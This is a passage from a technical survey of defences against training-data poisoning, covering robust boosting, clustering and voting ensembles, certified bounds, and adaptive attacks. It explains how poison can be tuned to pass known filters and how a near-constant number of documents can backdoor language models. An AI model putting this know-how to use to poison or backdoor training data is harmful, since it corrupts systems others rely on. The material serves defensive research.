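In regression, a poisoner can also give a sample an extreme target value. Gradient boosting normally sets each leaf to the average residual of its samples. In 2001, Friedman proposed two alternatives that limit the influence of a single target value.

The least absolute deviation (LAD) version minimises the sum of the absolute residuals. It fits each tree to the signs of the residuals, so every sample contributes +1 or −1 to the choice of splits, however large its residual. It then sets each leaf's value to the median of the residuals in that leaf.

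Suppose a leaf holds residuals of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a poisoner changes the last to 100. The mean rises from 1.0 to 20.8, but the median stays at 1.0. If the poisoner instead changed the lowest value to 100, the median would rise only to 1.1.

Fitting trees to the signs of the residuals also makes a later tree less likely to isolate the poisoned sample. After the leaf is set to 1.0, the residuals are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 99, with signs −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. Isolating the poisoned sample removes only 31% of the variation in the signs, while separating the two lowest values from the other three removes 83%. With squared error, isolating the poisoned sample would remove more than 99.9% of the variation in the residuals.

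If a tree isolates a poisoned sample in its own leaf, the median gives no protection, because the median of one value is that value. The defender therefore needs a minimum leaf size, and even that fails if the poisoner controls the features and can place many poisoned samples in a region with few honest ones.

Friedman's Huber version of gradient boosting clips large residuals at a limit δ. To set a leaf's value, it takes the median residual and adds the average difference from the median, with each difference clipped to between −δ and δ. With δ = 0.5, the poisoned leaf above gets 1.0 + (−0.2 − 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.5)/5 = 1.06. This uses more of the information in clean data than the median does, but δ has to suit the spread of the clean residuals.

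Ju and Salibián-Barrera (2020), in *Robust Boosting for Regression Problems*, argue that the method goes wrong because it recalculates the spread of the residuals in every round. Suppose the clean targets range from 100 to 500 and the model starts by predicting 300 for everything. The residuals for clean samples then reach 200, so a poisoned target that is wrong by 150 doesn't stand out, and the first trees begin to fit it. Ju and Salibián-Barrera found this problem even in fairly simple experiments.

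Kégl's MedBoost (2003) uses the median for a different purpose, to protect the ensemble against a few bad weak learners. It combines the learners' predictions by a weighted median instead of a weighted sum. But it doesn't limit the weights of badly fitted samples, so one poisoned sample can still affect many learners. If the targets are only +1 and −1, the weighted median is the same as a weighted majority vote, and MedBoost reduces to AdaBoost.

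### RRBoost

Ju and Salibián-Barrera's own method, RRBoost, estimates the spread of the residuals while it fits the model. Its first stage looks for the model with the smallest robust spread σ, which it defines by

(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(rᵢ/σ) = ½

where the rᵢ are the residuals and ρ is Tukey's bisquare loss:

ρ(u) = 1 − (1 − (u/c)²)³ if |u| ≤ c, and 1 otherwise

For this stage, c is 1.547. Because ρ never exceeds 1, poison that makes up less than half of the data contributes less than ½ to the average. If σ grew without limit, the clean residuals would contribute almost nothing, so the average could not reach ½. The poisoner must therefore control half of the data to make σ arbitrarily large, which means the breakdown point is the same as that of the median absolute deviation.

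The first stage uses clean data inefficiently, so a second stage continues boosting from its result, with σ fixed and c raised to 4.685. The table shows how strongly one sample then influences the model, with residuals in units of σ and the Huber limit set at 1.5.

| Residual | Squared loss | LAD | Huber | RRBoost, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
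| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

RRBoost therefore ignores samples it fits very badly, much as BrownBoost does, and it risks ignoring clean samples in the same way. If it started from the median of all the targets, clean samples with unusually high or low targets could have residuals so large that they would have no influence, and the model might never learn to predict them. Ju and Salibián-Barrera instead start from a single regression tree that minimises absolute residuals, which brings the predictions close enough to most clean targets for those samples to influence training.

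In simulations and on real data, RRBoost predicted about as well as ordinary gradient boosting when there were no outliers. When there were outliers, it had lower errors than the other robust methods and was better at identifying which features mattered. The tests measured resistance to outliers and did not include an attacker who chose the targets to do as much damage as possible.

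## Ensembles that remove poisoned samples or outvote them

Boosting gives every training sample a weight, and a defender can use these weights to look for poisoned samples without keeping the boosted model. The defender can then remove or relabel the suspicious samples, or leave them in and build the ensemble so that they affect too few of its members to change the vote.

### High weight as a warning sign

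AdaBoost quickly gives mislabelled samples high weights, and *Robust and Efficient Boosting Method using the Conditional Risk* (2018) finds that these weights stay high as training continues. A defender could therefore run AdaBoost for a few rounds and inspect the samples with the highest weights.

But a sample's weight depends only on which weak learners got it wrong and how large their votes were. The flipped sample that reached 98 times its initial weight in five rounds would have gained just as much weight if an honest annotator had mislabelled it. A correctly labelled but difficult sample that four of the weak learners get wrong reaches 24 times its initial weight in the same five rounds.

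Confusing poison with honest mistakes does little harm if the defender only wants to clean the data, since both kinds of label are wrong. However, the defender can't tell from the weights whether anyone is attacking. Confusing poison with difficult samples does more harm, because the defender then deletes rare but valid cases.

The weak learners' individual votes are more informative than a sample's weight. Most learners tend to agree with one another and disagree with the label when the label is wrong, whereas they tend to disagree with one another when the sample is difficult. *Vote-boosting ensembles* (2016) uses this distinction during training by setting the weights according to how much the learners agree, regardless of the label, which avoids putting too much emphasis on outliers with wrong labels. A defender could similarly flag a sample only when a large majority of the learners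 disagree with its label.

Using boosting weights to find poisoned samples fails when the poison follows a pattern that the ensemble can learn. Samples with a backdoor trigger gain weight together until some weak learner responds to the trigger. That learner matches all their given labels, so their weights fall, while isolated difficult samples keep high weights. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that boosting may fit systematic noise, which can be hard to notice if the test set contains the same noise.

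### Correcting flipped labels

A defender who suspects a label is wrong can also change it and keep the sample. *Data sanitization against label flipping attacks using AdaBoost-based semi-supervised learning technology* (Li, Cheng and Zhang, 2021) describes one such method, AdaSSL. It combines AdaBoost with semi-supervised learning, which uses both labelled and unlabelled samples, to correct labels before the final model is trained.

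They tested AdaSSL on five public datasets against an attack called entropy label flipping, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. They then trained six ordinary kinds of classifier on the corrected data, including decision trees, support vector machines and a small neural network. AdaSSL made the classifiers more robust, and at 10% noise it did significantly better than the leading label-noise defences they compared it with. Unlike the best earlier semi-supervised defence, it needs no additional dataset.

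Correcting labels suits label flipping because the features of a flipped sample are genuine and worth keeping. An image with a backdoor trigger and a corrected label also teaches the model to ignore the trigger, but correction suits backdoors less well because in a clean-label attack the poisoned samples already have correct labels.

### Subsets that don't help one another

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) look for groups of samples instead of individual suspicious ones in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (earlier titled *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks Using Ensembles of Weak Learners*). They start from the idea that training on images with a trigger shouldn't make a model better at clean images, and vice versa.

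To make this precise, let e(S | T) be the average error on a set S of a model trained on a random share α of S and T combined, and let e(S) be the same quantity when T is empty. The set T is *incompatible* with S if

e(S) ≤ e(S | T)

so that adding T to the training data doesn't help with S. Now take any mixture of clean samples C and poisoned samples P. Its error is the average of the errors on the two parts, weighted by their sizes:

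|C ∪ P| · e(C ∪ P) = |C| · e(C | P) + |P| · e(P | C)

If the clean data C and the poisoned data P are incompatible, a model trained on only one of them has no higher error on that part than a model trained on both. At least one part must therefore have an error, when trained on alone, no higher than that of the whole mixture. If every subset of C is also incompatible with every subset of P, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

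Checking every subset is impossible, so Jin and colleagues approximate the search:

1. Start with the whole dataset as the current set.
2. Train a model on a random quarter of each class in the current set.
3. Compute the model's loss on every sample in the dataset, and average it with the losses from earlier steps.
4. Make the samples with the lowest losses the new current set, keeping fewer each time.
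5. Repeat from step 2 until the set reaches a chosen size, such as 12% of the data.
6. Set this subset aside and begin again with the remaining samples.

Unlike boosting, this procedure concentrates on the samples that are easiest for the current model, in the hope that each subset will contain only one kind of sample.

The defender still has to find out which subsets are clean. A separate model is trained on each subset and votes for every subset on which it gets fewer than half of the samples wrong. The defender weights each vote by the size of the subset that model was trained on, and keeps the subsets that receive more than half of the models' total weight. Suppose 1,000 samples fall into clean subsets of 300, 250 and 150 and a poisoned subset of 300. Each clean subset receives a weight of at least 700 out of 1,000. The poisoned subset receives at most its own 300, so the defender discards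 it.

Jin and colleagues call this step boosting because it combines weak learners, but it has no sequence of rounds and no sample weights. They prove that it finds exactly the clean subsets under four conditions: every subset is entirely clean or entirely poisoned, more than half of the data are clean, a model trained on one clean subset beats guessing on the others, and it doesn't beat guessing on poisoned ones. Clean data could fail the third condition. For example, if a few of the images are drawings and the rest are photographs, models trained on the photographs may do no better than guessing on the drawings, and the majority will then vote to remove them.

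### Results against three kinds of backdoor

The tested version departs from the theorem. It runs the search three times, which gives 24 models for CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) and 12 for a traffic-sign dataset. The models vote on individual samples, and the defender keeps a sample if the most common prediction matches its label or its loss is in the lower half of its class. For CIFAR-10, a final round of training recovers some of the clean images that the vote rejected.

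Some attacks added a small patch or a larger watermark, such as a peace sign, to images and changed their labels. A clean-label attack distorted images before adding patches. Most attacks poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of one class. For CIFAR-10, that is at most 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set. Jin and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the trigger then changed fewer than 1% of predictions.

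| Attack | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch, one class to another | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, patch, all classes to one | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, patch, every class to the next | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, clean label | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
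| Traffic signs, watermark | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Total | 50 of 55 | 48 of 55 | 36 of 55 |

The defence succeeded in 134 of 165 cases. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 93% to 91% for CIFAR-10 and hardly changed for the traffic signs. The loss on CIFAR-10 is understandable, since in the one-class patch tests the defence typically threw away about 3,800 clean images from the set of 50,000.

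In those tests, incompatibility clustering succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, and the next best defence in 5. When 10% of the bird images carried a patch and the label "dog", the backdoor worked 83% of the time without a defence, 81% after the spectral filter of Tran, Li and Madry, and 0.6% after incompatibility clustering. But with 20% of the birds poisoned, incompatibility clustering missed 981 of the 1,000 poisoned images and the backdoor worked 74% of the time, so a method that judges samples in groups can evidently accept a whole group of poisoned ones.

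Jin and colleagues also measured incompatibility directly on CIFAR-10. Adding poison lowered overall accuracy on clean images for all three kinds of attack. In the clean-label attacks, however, accuracy on the poisoned class rose, so poison can help with part of the clean data. In another test, the attacker could run the clustering on clean data and use the result to choose which images to poison. The defence succeeded in 20 of these 24 cases.

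### One sample, one vote

Outvoting poisoned samples does not require identifying them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and returns the label with the most votes.

A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's contents. If the rule used the sample's position in the file, adding one sample at the start would move all the others into different parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k, the number of parts. They also sort the data within each part and fix the random seeds, so the same part always produces the same model.

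Adding or deleting a sample then changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose that 50 models vote on an image, with 35 votes for "stop sign", 12 for "speed limit" and 3 for other labels. The most damaging change moves a vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the gap of 23 by two. After 11 such changes the count is 24 to 23, and "stop sign" still wins. A twelfth reverses the result. In general, a prediction with n₁ votes against n₂ for the runner-up withstands

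⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

additions or deletions, or one fewer if the two would then tie and the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up. Altering an existing sample counts as a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The example therefore withstands 11 samples that a poisoner adds, but the guarantee covers only five that a poisoner alters.

Sequential boosting provides no such count, because each round depends on the one before and a single altered sample can affect every round. Capping the weights limits only how much the sample can influence each round.

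The voting guarantee doesn't depend on how the poisoner designs the samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't already fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Each model sees only 1/k of the data. The table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's tests, and how many changes to the training data at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

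| Data and type of change | Models | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

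With 3,000 models, each one trains on about 20 digits and is right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, an ensemble of 50 models is only 70% accurate, and for half of the images its vote is guaranteed to withstand nine changes to the 50,000 training samples. The highest possible guarantee is k/2 changes for k models, so it rises as models are added, but on CIFAR-10 the individual models become so weak that the actual guarantee falls.

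The results for label flips are much better because the poisoner can't change the images. So every model can learn general visual features from all 50,000 images without labels, and needs the labels in its own part of the data only for the last step.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets more from the same data by reusing each sample in several models according to a fixed pattern. Jin and colleagues, who cite it as the state of the art in 2022, report that it certifies only 16% of CIFAR-10 images against 50 poisoned ones. Their own method often handled 1,000 poisoned images, but it offers no guarantee.

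### Random subsets

Bagging trains each model on a random subset of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove that this also gives a guarantee against poisoning if the subsets are small enough. In their main example, each of 1,000 models is trained on 100 MNIST digits drawn with replacement.

Suppose a poisoner alters 100 of the 60,000 digits. The chance that a model's 100 draws avoid all of them is

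(1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰ = 85%

so on average the poison reaches only 15% of the models. In the worst case, all of these switch from the correct label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 31 percentage points. A prediction is therefore safe if the winning label leads by more than that, for example with 70% of the votes against 30%.

Jia and colleagues report a *certified accuracy* of 91.1% against 100 altered, added or deleted training digits. This is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any such attack. The figure is estimated from a sample of 1,000 models, so it holds with 99.9% confidence, whereas Levine and Feizi's guarantee is certain. Jia and colleagues also prove that no stronger guarantee for bagging is possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

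Ordinary bagging gives no comparable protection, because each model trains on a random sample as large as the whole training set, so a single poisoned example reaches about 63% of the models. Small subsets solve this but make each model weaker. In the tests, larger subsets gave higher accuracy when there was no poison, but accuracy fell faster as the poison increased.

All of these guarantees ensure only that the poison can't change a prediction, not that the prediction is right. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the example of a classifier that labels everything negative whatever its training data, and so is perfectly stable. Their alternative returns a label and a contamination fraction, and the label is certain to be correct if the poisoner controls no more than that fraction of the training data. This guarantee requires the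 extra assumption that the true rule belongs to a known family, such as straight-line boundaries. The method can guarantee a label only where all the rules in the family that fit the data well agree on it.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The loss of accuracy might be a flaw of voting or a limit on every defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suspect the latter. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to make an accurate prediction on some input. They conjecture that with N training samples, no defence can tolerate more than about

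N/n

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The reason is that if a poisoner controls N/n of the samples, a random selection of n contains one poisoned sample on average, so the learner can't count on getting the clean information it needs.

Wang and colleagues prove this conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, the data fall into ten perfectly separate clusters, and the learner only has to match each label to its cluster. It needs roughly ten samples to see the relevant cluster at all. A poisoner can pick two clusters and swap the labels of half the samples in each, which alters a tenth of the data. Both clusters then contain equal numbers of both labels, so no method can tell which label belongs to which cluster. They also prove the conjecture for normally distributed classes and for a problem that learners can solve only by memorising each input, but not in general.

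If the conjecture is right, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 images chooses the correct label 40 percentage points more often than the runner-up. A training set of 50,000 images can then be split among 50 models, which produce an average gap of 20 votes and withstand about ten changes. If a better learner needed 500 images to reach the same margin, the same data could be split among 100 models, which would withstand about 20 changes.

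Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the models more varied training images, made by automatically transforming the originals. On CIFAR-10, a model then needed about half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the ensemble tolerated twice as many changes. On traffic signs, a model needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the ensemble tolerated more than three times as many changes. Accuracy did not fall in either case.

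An earlier result from Levine and Feizi is consistent with this. Their task was only to tell 1s from 7s, and the poisoner could only flip labels. Predictions for 95.5% of the test digits stayed correct despite 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. That is 46% of the labels, close to the limit of one half. Features learned without labels probably separate the two digits so well that a few labels are enough to tell them apart.

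### Voting ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Hashing spreads poisoned samples evenly over the models, so ten of them can spoil ten votes, when they could spoil only one if they were all in the same model. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, therefore score each sample for signs of poisoning and use the scores to decide which model trains on it. They remove no samples, so the defender doesn't lose any data to false alarms.

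They report that the method is more robust than existing ensembles, even with a moderate number of models, provided that the training set is robust enough to begin with. They tested it on tabular data with two classes, against an attacker who flips labels without knowing the model or the defence. The method also lacks the simple guarantee of partition voting, because a sample's score depends on the rest of the training set. One added sample could therefore change other samples' scores and move them to different models.

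The standard guarantee is pessimistic because it treats a model's vote as lost after a single change to its data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the networks' internal details to calculate how much label poisoning such an ensemble can actually withstand. In the earlier vote of 35 to 12, for example, if it took three flipped labels in a model's part of the data to change its vote, the poisoner would need 36 flips to change the 12 votes required. The prediction would therefore withstand 35 flips instead of 11.

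Developers adjust a language model's behaviour with preference data, which record the answers people prefer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tests voting as a defence against poisoning of this data. The attack altered 10% of the data to promote a chosen subject in the output. Against a single model, it succeeded 36% of the time for the subject "Trump" and 24% for "Starbucks". Against 20 models that trained on separate parts of the data and voted on each word or word fragment, the rates were 1.5% and 1.6%.

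No vote count could have guaranteed this result, because 20 votes can withstand at most ten changed samples, and the poison had probably reached every model. Disagreement between the models may partly explain it. If each of 20 models independently chose the poisoned output 36% of the time, at least 11 would choose it at the same time only about 6% of the time. Each model also trained on fewer poisoned samples.

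Graphs are harder to protect because the training data include links between items as well as labels, and both are often sparse. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) finds that splitting the labels into more parts makes the ensemble less accurate if nothing else is done. Having the models infer missing labels restores clean accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most cases when the poisoner can alter only labels. If the poisoner can alter both labels and links, the data usually support only about ten parts, and the ensemble has almost no guaranteed protection against even one poisoned label or link.

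## What a poisoner who knows the defence can still do

In the ten-value example, the robust score flags the three poisoned values because the poisoner put them at 14. A poisoner who knows that the threshold is 3.5 can put them at 11.6 instead. The median is still 10.15 and the MAD still 0.30, so each poisoned value scores 1.45/0.445 = 3.3, and the filter flags nothing. The mean of the data is then 10.48, compared with 10.0 for the clean values alone, while the median has moved only to 10.15.

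### The budget under a threshold

Every threshold leaves the poisoner a budget. If a filter accepts values up to k standard deviations from the centre, a poisoner with a share ε of the data can shift the mean by about

ε × k

standard deviations. The budget grows if the defender computes the median and the MAD from the poisoned data, because one-sided poison raises both. The table assumes normal clean data and a threshold of 3.5, and gives everything in clean standard deviations from the true centre.

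| Share of poison | Highest value that passes | Shift of the mean after filtering | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 11 | 4.4 | 0.97 |

A stricter threshold reduces the poisoner's budget but also discards more clean data. With 10% poison and a threshold of 2, the mean still shifts by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the filter discards about 2% of the clean values.

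A defender who needs only one number can use the median instead of a filter. Training a classifier is harder because defenders usually filter the data and then minimise the average loss over what remains. The poisoner then has a budget in every feature at once, which is why the one-dimensional rule failed in the 10,000-feature example. The damage the poisoner can do with that budget depends on the data and the model.

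### A limit on the worst case

Testing a filter against known attacks can't show that it will survive a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any poison that passes a given filter. They assumed that the attacker knows the defender's method and all of the clean data, and adds εn poisoned samples to n clean ones. (Their ε is relative to the clean data, so 3% means three poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones.)

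The defender deletes every sample outside an accepted region F and trains a linear classifier, a support vector machine, on the rest. For a sample with features x and label y, which is +1 or −1, a model θ has the hinge loss

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − yθ·x)

This is zero for samples that the model classifies correctly with room to spare, and at least 1 for samples that it gets wrong.

The limit follows in four steps.

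1. If the training set is large and the model doesn't overfit, its loss on new data is close to its loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses can't be negative, so the loss on the clean data is no higher than the loss on the clean and poisoned data together.
3. Training minimises that combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss is no higher than that of any other model θ.
4. For a fixed θ, the worst possible poison sits entirely at the point in F where θ has the highest loss.

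The trained model's average loss on clean data is therefore at most

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; clean samples) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in F

for every θ, and the defender can search for the θ that gives the lowest value. Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a highest loss within F of 1.5. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. Each misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is also at most 9.5%. If F were large enough to contain a point with a loss of 10, the limit would be 0.35. The argument also assumes that the filter removes few clean samples that matter to the model.

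Steinhardt and colleagues used two filters together. The sphere filter removes samples that are too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class centres, so the poison could not affect the filter. On two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, the certified limits on test error were 7% and 10% even with 30% poison. The strongest attack they found reached only 4%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the reviews' 89,527 word features, most of which have little to do with whether a review is positive. Irrelevant features enlarge the region the filter accepts without moving the class centres apart. The computed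 limit for the reviews was also well above the error their attack caused, so the true worst case could be higher than 23%.

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, this raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, and on the dogs and fish from 1% to 22%. The poison shifted the estimated centres, which rotated the line along which the slab filter measures, so the filter accepted samples far outside the original region. With 5% poison or less, the defence still protected the digits. Steinhardt and colleagues used plain means as the estimated centres, and concluded that outlier removal must itself be robust to attack. This is an argument for median-based centres, which they did not test.

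A developer needs clean data to compute the certificate, so it can help them choose between designs but can't guarantee the performance of a deployed system. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. It limits only the overall error, so a backdoor could work while that error stays well within the limit.

### Five filters that the poison was designed to pass

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. The filters scored samples by

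- distance from the class centre,
- distance along the line between the class centres,
- loss under a model trained on all the data,
- distance from the main directions of variation, much as in the PCA detector, and
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues designed the poison to pass all five filters, then ran each filter separately and took the lowest resulting error as the attack's score. The table gives their best results with 3% poison.

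| Task | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| All ten digits | 784 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron spam | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

None of the earlier attacks tested got past the filters. On the Enron emails, an improved version of the 2017 attack reached an error of only 10.0% against the loss filter, while the new attack reached more than 20%. A defender who had tested only against older attacks would have thought the filters much safer than they were.

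The filter based on distance from the class centre was essential, because without it a poisoned sample can lie arbitrarily far from the centre and do unlimited damage. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did so on Enron. The other two filters added almost nothing. Poisoned samples that lie close together are one another's nearest neighbours, and a group of them can create its own direction of variation, so both filters fail to remove them.

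Two other defences also failed. Discarding samples with a high loss, which is similar to what TRIM does in regression, can miss poisoned samples because their loss can be low once the model has adapted to them. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters to limit the influence of any one sample, tended to increase the error in the tests because a more restricted model can't fit both the poison and the clean data.

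A 3% share of poison can do this much harm because the hinge loss has no upper limit. If a defender could minimise the number of misclassified samples instead, the poison could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or 3.1 percentage points here. With the hinge loss, the test error on Enron rose by almost 21 percentage points. However, minimising the number of errors is computationally hard in general.

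Two papers from 2026 report that defences can also fail in regression and federated learning. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that existing defences failed against poisoned data made to look ordinary, and that some did worse than no defence. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, report a federated learning attack that bypassed eight defences across six datasets without any communication between the malicious clients.

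### Poison that sits among the clean data

A poisoner who wants to ruin overall accuracy usually has to weaken the poison to get it past a filter. Backdoors and clean-label attacks involve less of a trade-off, because a small trigger changes few of a sample's features, and a clean-label sample also carries the label a human expert would give it.

Research on defences often overlooks attackers who adapt to the defence. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 58% considered such an attacker. The share was 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Most papers tested attacks with changed labels and visible triggers, and few tested clean-label attacks.

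In tests by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the defences that best suppressed the clean-label attack Narcissus did so by reducing accuracy on clean images to below 10%. A defence called Trap and Replace offered a better compromise, limiting the attack's success rate to about 22% with clean accuracy of about 53%. Methods that filter outliers, including spectral signatures, often preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor working.

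A defence that stops difficult attacks may still fail against easy ones. In one comparison, the simple BadNets attack still worked 93.8% of the time after incompatibility clustering, a defence that had stopped most attacks in its designers' tests. The two studies used different datasets and proportions of poisoned data, which may explain the difference.

Beta poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues published in 2021, makes samples that resemble an average member of one class but carry the label of another. A distance filter that ignores labels gives these samples some of the lowest outlier scores in the dataset. A filter that measures each sample's distance from the class named by its label does better only if the classes are far apart.

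Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, noticed that the poisoned samples lie suspiciously close to one another and to the mean of the other class. They built four checks on this:

- The first flags a sample whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually *small*.
- The second flags a sample that is unusually close to the other class's mean.
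- The third groups samples by that same distance and flags the closest group.
- The fourth compares the most common label among a sample's nearest neighbours with the most common label among twice as many neighbours, and flags the sample if the two differ.

They tested the checks with 20% poison on two pairs of classes: handwritten 4s and 6s, and photographs of aeroplanes and ships. The first two checks found all of the poison with no false alarms. The third was perfect on the digits, but 5% of the photographs it flagged were clean. The fourth found nearly all of the poison, but 45% of the digits and 38% of the photographs it flagged were clean.

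These results are probably optimistic. Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which a defender can't do without knowing which samples are poisoned. The second and third checks also require the defender to know which class the attacker is targeting. The first check averages over the nearest tenth of the dataset. With 20% poison, all of those neighbours can be poisoned samples, but with 1% poison, most of them would be clean, which would weaken the signal.

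The first check also does the opposite of the usual neighbour filter, which removes isolated samples. A defender could use both and accept only samples with ordinary spacing, but poison with ordinary spacing would still pass. Gulciftci and Gursoy left the study of attacks designed to evade their checks to future work.

### When a few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack on a language model stayed nearly constant as models and training sets grew. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.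 Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

A breakdown point of 50% doesn't protect against backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor and that the training set has 10 million documents. The contamination fraction is then 0.005%, which can shift the median of any normally distributed feature by at most about 0.00006 standard deviations. The median and the MAD are almost exactly right, but the backdoor still works because it doesn't depend on shifting any average.

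Accurate estimates also don't make the poisoned documents easy to find. On a single normally distributed feature, the robust score with a threshold of 3.5 would flag about 4,650 clean documents out of 10 million. Even if it also flagged all 500 poisoned documents, they would make up only a tenth of the total flagged. If the poisoned documents had ordinary scores, it would flag almost none of them.

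Voting ensembles do better in principle but require many models. To guarantee a prediction against 500 added documents, the winning answer must lead by about 1,000 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 1,000 separate language models. A smaller ensemble might still help, though without a guarantee. If a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of documents in each model's training data, then splitting the data evenly among 20 models would force the poisoner to add about 20 times as many documents to backdoor all of them. Souly and colleagues' result suggests that the number is roughly fixed, but they studied single models, not ensembles.

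### Boosting proofs and boosting tests

Some boosting guarantees already hold against a poisoner who knows the defence. They include the guarantees for SmoothBoost, its extension by Blanc and colleagues, and Gavinsky's smooth booster.

The proven guarantees are weak at the levels of poison in Koh and colleagues' tests. With 3% poison and a weak learner that tolerates 10% noise, the η/κ limit on the poison's weight means that SmoothBoost's proof guarantees only a training error below 30%. The filters that Koh and colleagues attacked had errors of 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB. The models and data are different, but the proven limit is no better than the errors measured when those filters failed.

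The variants that look most practical have weaker evidence against a deliberate poisoner.

| Method | Poison covered by a proof | Poison used in tests |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothBoost | Arbitrary replacement of a random share of samples | None |
| Massart-noise booster | Label flips with a capped probability | None |
| RMBoost | Chosen label flips | Random flips, and flips aimed at LogitBoost |
| BrownBoost and RobustBoost | No comparable guarantee | Random flips, and flips aimed at LogitBoost |
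| RRBoost | Applies to its estimate of spread, up to half of the data | Outliers not chosen to defeat it |

No published work appears to test BrownBoost, RobustBoost, RRBoost or the median-based version of gradient boosting against poison designed for them. Each method limits the influence of extreme samples more than that of moderate ones, so tests with extreme outliers use the kind of poison these methods handle best.

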